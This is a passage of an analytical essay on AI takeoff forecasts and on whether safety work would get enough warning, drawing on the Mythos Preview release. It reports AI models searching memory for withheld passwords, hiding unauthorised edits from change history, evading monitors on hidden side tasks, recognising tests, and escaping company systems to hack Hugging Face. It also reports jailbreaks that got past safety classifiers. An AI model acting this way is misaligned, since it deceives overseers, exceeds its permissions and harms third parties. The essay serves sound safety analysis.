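The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mostly changed dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because both had decided that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he considered required for the Automated Coder, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one.

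*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. After weighing all the methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

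The August version also made very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions had left out the time it takes to train a new model, so AI benefited from better software immediately. Correcting this slowed the takeoff somewhat, for the reason Ord gives. Halstead suspected that other delays were missing too. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of taking at least six months from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he also shortened the slowest takeoffs, because the model still left out automated chip research.

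The third revision, in November, drew on METR's study of Anthropic. The company's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast, and METR thought AI had caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) therefore concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

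They reached these dates partly by keeping only the simulations in which AI had already multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later, because it meant that the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of those simulations. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

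Selecting simulations in this way is reasonable if the model is right and progress happens to be near the fast end of its predictions. But the model gave this result a probability of less than 4%, which is also evidence that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, its fastest simulations may be a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors that could explain the surprise and reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model, but they assume that a short period of unusually fast progress will continue.

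Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR's findings but came to think that forecasters had overreacted. He suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration. METR had found that computing power for training did not explain much of it, but experiments use computing power too. If he is right, less of the acceleration comes from feedback, and the acceleration will continue only as long as Anthropic keeps adding chips.

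Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says it would be a mistake to rule out superintelligence that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR described evidence that, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she also thought the debate urgently needed far more and better evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

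### Objections and replies

**Diminishing returns.** Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. One of his main objections is that ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

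The models already include diminishing returns as β, and the chip example does not rule out an explosion. Density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort came with almost five doublings of density, and feedback requires only one. Estimates for software are much closer to one, so diminishing returns are a more serious objection there. Returns could also fall below one later, when AI has found most of the possible improvements, and an explosion would then stop early, perhaps before it produced anything far beyond human ability.

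**Bottlenecks.** Thorstad also argues that research can't go much faster than its slowest essential part, such as experiments or work that must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel research could delay an explosion even after AI automates AI research and supplies millions of virtual researchers. The speed-up depends on λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. A million times as many researchers make progress about 63,000 times as fast if λ is 0.8, 1,000 times as fast if it is 0.5, and 16 times as fast if it is 0.2, which is near the middle of METR's range for the effect of extra labour.

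Defenders of fast takeoff can answer that AIs doing research might also think faster than people, share what they learn and choose better experiments, which would help with work that has to happen in sequence. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but people still direct the research there, so a bottleneck that appears only when AI does almost everything would not be visible yet.

**Modest gains from huge inputs.** In several fields, including chess, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly. Thorstad takes this as evidence that even exponential growth in software or hardware might bring only steady gains in intelligence. The objection is strongest against people who speak of intelligence as if it had a natural scale. Ord agrees that nobody knows how to measure intelligence, but points out that many recent models avoid the problem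 by measuring efficiency. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which could transform research even if no single AI became much more intelligent. But a model of labour cannot show how soon AI would become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than the best humans.

**Scarce data.** AI might run out of suitable data to learn from. The AI Futures Model assumes that the supply of useful data grows in proportion to improvements in algorithms, and Lifland moved his dates somewhat later because this assumption might be wrong. The shortage could be worst after AI has automated its own research. Tadepalli notes that many people who expect superintelligence late think AI will still need data from other fields, which better AI research cannot provide. He finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely. METR measured acceleration only in AI research, so its result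 is not evidence against this view.

Kokotajlo replies that companies could learn from all the AI agents already in use, which might make up for each one's slow learning. He also thinks accelerated research would soon produce methods that need less data. Both are possible, but adding researchers doesn't speed up the collection of some data. If doctors need five years to learn whether a treatment prevents a disease from returning, a million AI researchers can't get the result in a month unless they find a reliable substitute for the trial.

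**The numbers rest on weak evidence.** The AI Futures Project says that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. Even the better-studied ones are uncertain, and estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten. A simulation can turn such guesses into a precise percentage without making them more reliable. The 26% and 43% are best read as consequences of Lifland's beliefs. His own adjustment of the second figure by 17 percentage points indicates how much the model leaves open.

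### What the models cannot estimate

None of these models estimates the probability that a new idea will make AGI arrive abruptly. They treat software, computing power and staff as quantities that change smoothly. Progress in a simulation may be faster or slower than the median, and may become very steep, but no simulation includes a discovery that suddenly turns a weak system into AGI. The models assume no such jump, so their results are not evidence against Byrnes's prediction of a new, brain-like method.

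Modellers could include such discoveries. Kokotajlo wondered whether to include some chance each year that a new method would change the slope of METR's trend. He would have to base that chance on evidence from outside the model, such as the history of technology or theories of how intelligence works. The August version does let coding tasks be automated almost all at once or in a more spread-out way as AI becomes more capable. That can make the final approach to the Automated Coder steeper, but AI still has to pass through every level of capability.

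Smooth curves also don't show that AI reaches its users in separate releases. If a company trains a new model every three months while its software efficiency doubles every month, each model is eight times as efficient as the last. Progress that is gradual inside the company could therefore look abrupt to everyone else. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate power.

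Lifland's 30% and 60% are not estimates of speed after AGI either, because the interval they cover starts too early. An Automated Coder can replace programmers but may still lack the judgment to direct research, let alone the ability to do most other cognitive work. AGI arrives somewhere between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. If that interval lasts eleven months, superintelligence could follow AGI by nine months or by two, depending on when AGI arrives. Both cases count as a takeoff of less than a year in Lifland's figures.

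## Whether safety work would have enough warning

If superintelligence could follow AGI within months, most safety work has to be ready before AGI exists. Whether it will be ready depends on warning time and lead time. Warning time runs from the first evidence that would justify action to the arrival of the dangerous capability. Lead time is how long people need, once they start, to produce working safeguards. AGI catches safety work unprepared when the warning time is shorter than the lead time, which can happen even if AGI doesn't arrive abruptly.

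### Warning time against lead time

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a work-year of 2,000 hours. METR's figures for November 2026 put the time horizon at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 27 to 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. If safeguards take 18 months to develop and developers start at once, they finish four months early. A jump equal to six months of progress would cut the 22 months to 16, and the safeguards would be about two months late.

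| Scenario | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 22 months | 18 months | 4 months to spare |
| A jump worth six months of progress | 16 months | 18 months | 2 months late |
| Steady but faster progress, doubling every 2.4 months | 15 months | 18 months | 3 months late |
| Steady progress, but work starts six months late | 16 months | 18 months | 2 months late |
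| The same jump, after preparation that shortened the work | 16 months | 12 months | 4 months to spare |

Six months of hesitation does as much harm here as the jump. The jump is far too small for AI Impacts' historical record to show how often such jumps occur. Its timing also matters, because everyone can see a jump in the first month and has 16 months to hire more people or simplify the plan, while nobody can respond to one that comes at the end.

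Nobody knows how much lead time safeguards really need. Suppose 12, 18 and 24 months are equally likely. With steady progress, safeguards are late only if they need 24 months, a one-in-three chance. After the jump, they are late if they need 18 or 24 months, a two-in-three chance. If an abrupt arrival has a 15% probability, as in the earlier worked example, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives abruptly and catches safety work unprepared, and a 28% chance that it arrives gradually and still catches safety work unprepared. A jump as extreme as Garfinkel's brain in a box might leave no usable warning, but that would raise the 10% only to 15%. These numbers are invented, but gradual arrivals will account for most of the danger whenever they are much more likely than abrupt ones and lead times are long.

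### Which safety work needs gradual progress

Developers learn about each new model partly from earlier ones. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes its earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals through so much use. If its training tended to produce such goals, staff would have seen signs of them, and they saw none. A new model trained in a similar way therefore probably lacks them too. Anthropic gave this "continuity argument" less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been. An even larger jump would weaken the argument further.

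Developers also use one model to check the next. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand sampled records of Mythos Preview's behaviour in training and rate how worrying each was. A weaker model can check a stronger one only if it can interpret the stronger model's behaviour. An early version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. If a new model were far more capable than the last, developers might have to choose between a checker that misses too much and letting the new model check itself.

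Writing rules after incidents depends most of all on gradual progress, because it requires accidents small enough to survive and then enough time to legislate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei complaining in June that policy, and especially legislation, "moves very slowly" while AI advances "at a lightning pace".

Other work can start before anyone has seen the dangerous system. Companies can secure their computers, rehearse their tests and decide which findings would stop a training run. Governments can hire experts and give regulators legal powers. But people who prepare early have to guess what they are preparing for. For example, a monitor that reads a language model's written reasoning would be useless for the kind of brain-like AI Byrnes expects if that AI did not reason in text.

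William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems need solving before there is an aligned superintelligence, though some people hope to solve alignment first and leave every other problem to it. New weapons might appear before AI can help control them. An agreement to share power after AGI has to be made before the intelligence explosion, presumably because whoever is ahead afterwards has little reason to sign.

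Slow procedures are another reason to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. More intelligence would not have shortened that notice period, but someone could have changed the rule beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing obstacles to the use of advanced AI in government, spreading data centres across democratic countries, and starting to design institutions for new problems such as the rights of digital beings.

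Their argument is mainly about speed after AGI, so it applies even if AGI surprises nobody. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

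In early 2026, signs during training suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model would be very capable. For the first time, the company checked a model for dangerous behaviour before allowing wide internal use, and the check lasted 24 hours.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since wide internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version widely | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to selected partners | 42 |
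| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 105 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends access for everyone | 108 |
| 1 July | Public access returns with an additional safeguard | 127 |

Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes what the 24-hour check missed. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no sign of coherent harmful goals and approved internal use. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. Early versions searched computer memory for passwords that staff had withheld, and one hid its unauthorised edits from a project's change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It said that when it first used these versions, it had not known how much risk they posed.

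The tests had failed to imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where most of this behaviour occurred. Some of it was also too rare to find in a day. The warning came from internal use instead, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. It considers the final version greatly improved. This worked because the failures were small enough to correct. Staff might be unable to undo the first serious failure of a far more capable model.

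In April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking skills. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, it was the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 to be initially unavailable to the public. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this, so a company with the same policy and a greater need for revenue could have released the model.

The safeguards for a public release did not exist yet. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it still had to make progress on detecting and blocking the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later.

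By 9 June, Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic could not yet distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough, so it sent most questions in those fields to Opus 4.8.

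This lead time was short because Anthropic already had classifiers to extend and accepted that they would block many harmless requests. Moving staff from other teams also shortened it, by doubling the number of people on the problem in the month before release (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Three days after the release, the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some of its own, could reproduce everything in the report. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned 19 days after the suspension. The episode suggests that a government can stop a model within days if it already has the legal power, but that judging whether the danger justifies stopping it takes longer.

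Delaying a public release gives safety work more time only against misuse by outsiders. Anthropic controlled when the public got the model, so it could wait until its classifiers were ready. It had no similar delay in which to prepare for the model's own behaviour inside the company, where wide use began after a single day of checks. Classifiers that redirect dangerous requests also help little when the request is harmless but the model uses a dangerous method to carry it out.

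### How warnings get lost

The first 42 days of Mythos Preview's use gave outsiders no warning, because that use was internal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal pattern. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, and their disclosures about this use are voluntary, irregular and based on their own measures. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Someone who relied on an annual report could have missed the entire change.

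Voluntary deadlines may not give safety work much more warning. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's policy called for a public discussion of risk within 30 days of some internal deployments. If the 30 days began on 24 February, the deadline was 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published anything. The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke its own rule, although it is debatable whether the rule covered this deployment.

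Even people with full access to a model can miss a jump in its abilities if their tests are too easy, as many hacking tests were for Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was left with noisy, backward-looking trends and its staff's subjective impressions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies run constantly renewed tests.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests, often when the model's written answers gave no indication of this. The company thought this rate low enough to trust the overall results. Pistillo and colleagues are less confident, and cite a case in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Human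 oversight is weakening more generally, as companies use AI to check more of the work done by other AI.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for this risk would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

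The April tests of Mythos Preview show how testing could fail to give enough warning. In one test, experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would have taken it as a serious sign if at least a third of them had given a 4. None did, and the median score was 2. But the lack of 4s doesn't show how close the model is to earning them, so the next model could reach the threshold with little warning from this measure.

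Another test gave more warning. Biologists used an AI model to plan laboratory work on a known virus, and graders counted the critical errors in their plans. The average fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would consider anything below 1.8 notable, so the scores show how far the model is from that threshold. However, the task relied on published methods, and a sudden improvement in original research might not change the scores.

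### The "no fire alarm" argument

People may also see a warning and do nothing. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Students in the second group looked to the actors, who seemed calm, to judge whether there was an emergency.

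Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because respected people would be able to say until the very end that something essential was missing and that AGI was decades away. Even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they achieved it two years later. The argument applies even if AGI arrives gradually, since steady progress might never produce a moment when people can act without looking foolish.

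Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often respond to evidence that builds up gradually, and that real fire alarms often fail to make them leave. Events in July 2026 support her claim about gradual evidence. An internal OpenAI model escaped the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had at least partly halted work to deal with its alignment problems. That month 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning of a real risk that AI would soon develop faster than people could understand or control.

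Senior people at rival companies had publicly agreed that there might be an emergency, which is close to the common knowledge Yudkowsky thought would be missing. Yet AI progress had not slowed by November, so embarrassment was evidently not the only obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

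Another answer to Yudkowsky is to choose the alarm in advance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide now which observable events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Governments would then not have to argue about whether it is time to act, but the trigger has to come early enough. If "several weeks" means 80 hours of work, AI in the illustration would pass the trigger in under six months and reach 2,000-hour tasks about 17 months later. Safeguards that took 18 months to build would be ready about a month after that, even if work on them began the day AI passed the trigger.

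### Measures to buy time

"Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that companies and countries would have to slow down together, and that each would need a way to verify that the others were doing so. Because nobody can build such a system in the week after an emergency, developing the tools early could greatly shorten the lead time of a later slowdown, though it would not add any warning time.

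Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the statement understated the danger. He was glad its signatories admitted that society might need to buy time, but he saw little use in spending that time on security measures, because he does not expect them to restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, adequate safeguards could take decades to develop, and a short delay would not be enough.

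Amodei made a more specific proposal in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the legislation he outlined, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the illustration, the jump made safeguards two months late. One such wait would cover that delay if it held back the dangerous model for its full length and every leading developer observed it. Three waits would add six to nine months.

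For Mythos Preview, a wait that began on 24 February would have ended between 25 April and 25 May, giving Anthropic two or three months for checks instead of one day. But the worst behaviour appeared when staff gave the model real work, so a wait would help much less if it kept the model idle. Testers would need to reproduce long working sessions in a place where mistakes did no harm, which Anthropic had found difficult.

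A delay can also make later progress more abrupt, as Christiano warned. The risk is small for a wait of 60 to 90 days, because that holds back less than one doubling of the time horizon at the current pace. The risk would be much greater after a pause of several years in which chips and ideas kept accumulating.

The White House has set the nearest deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. These commitments are voluntary and do not slow AI development, but they could give outsiders an earlier view of models like Mythos Preview if the standards cover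 internal use and the auditors can report their findings before a release.
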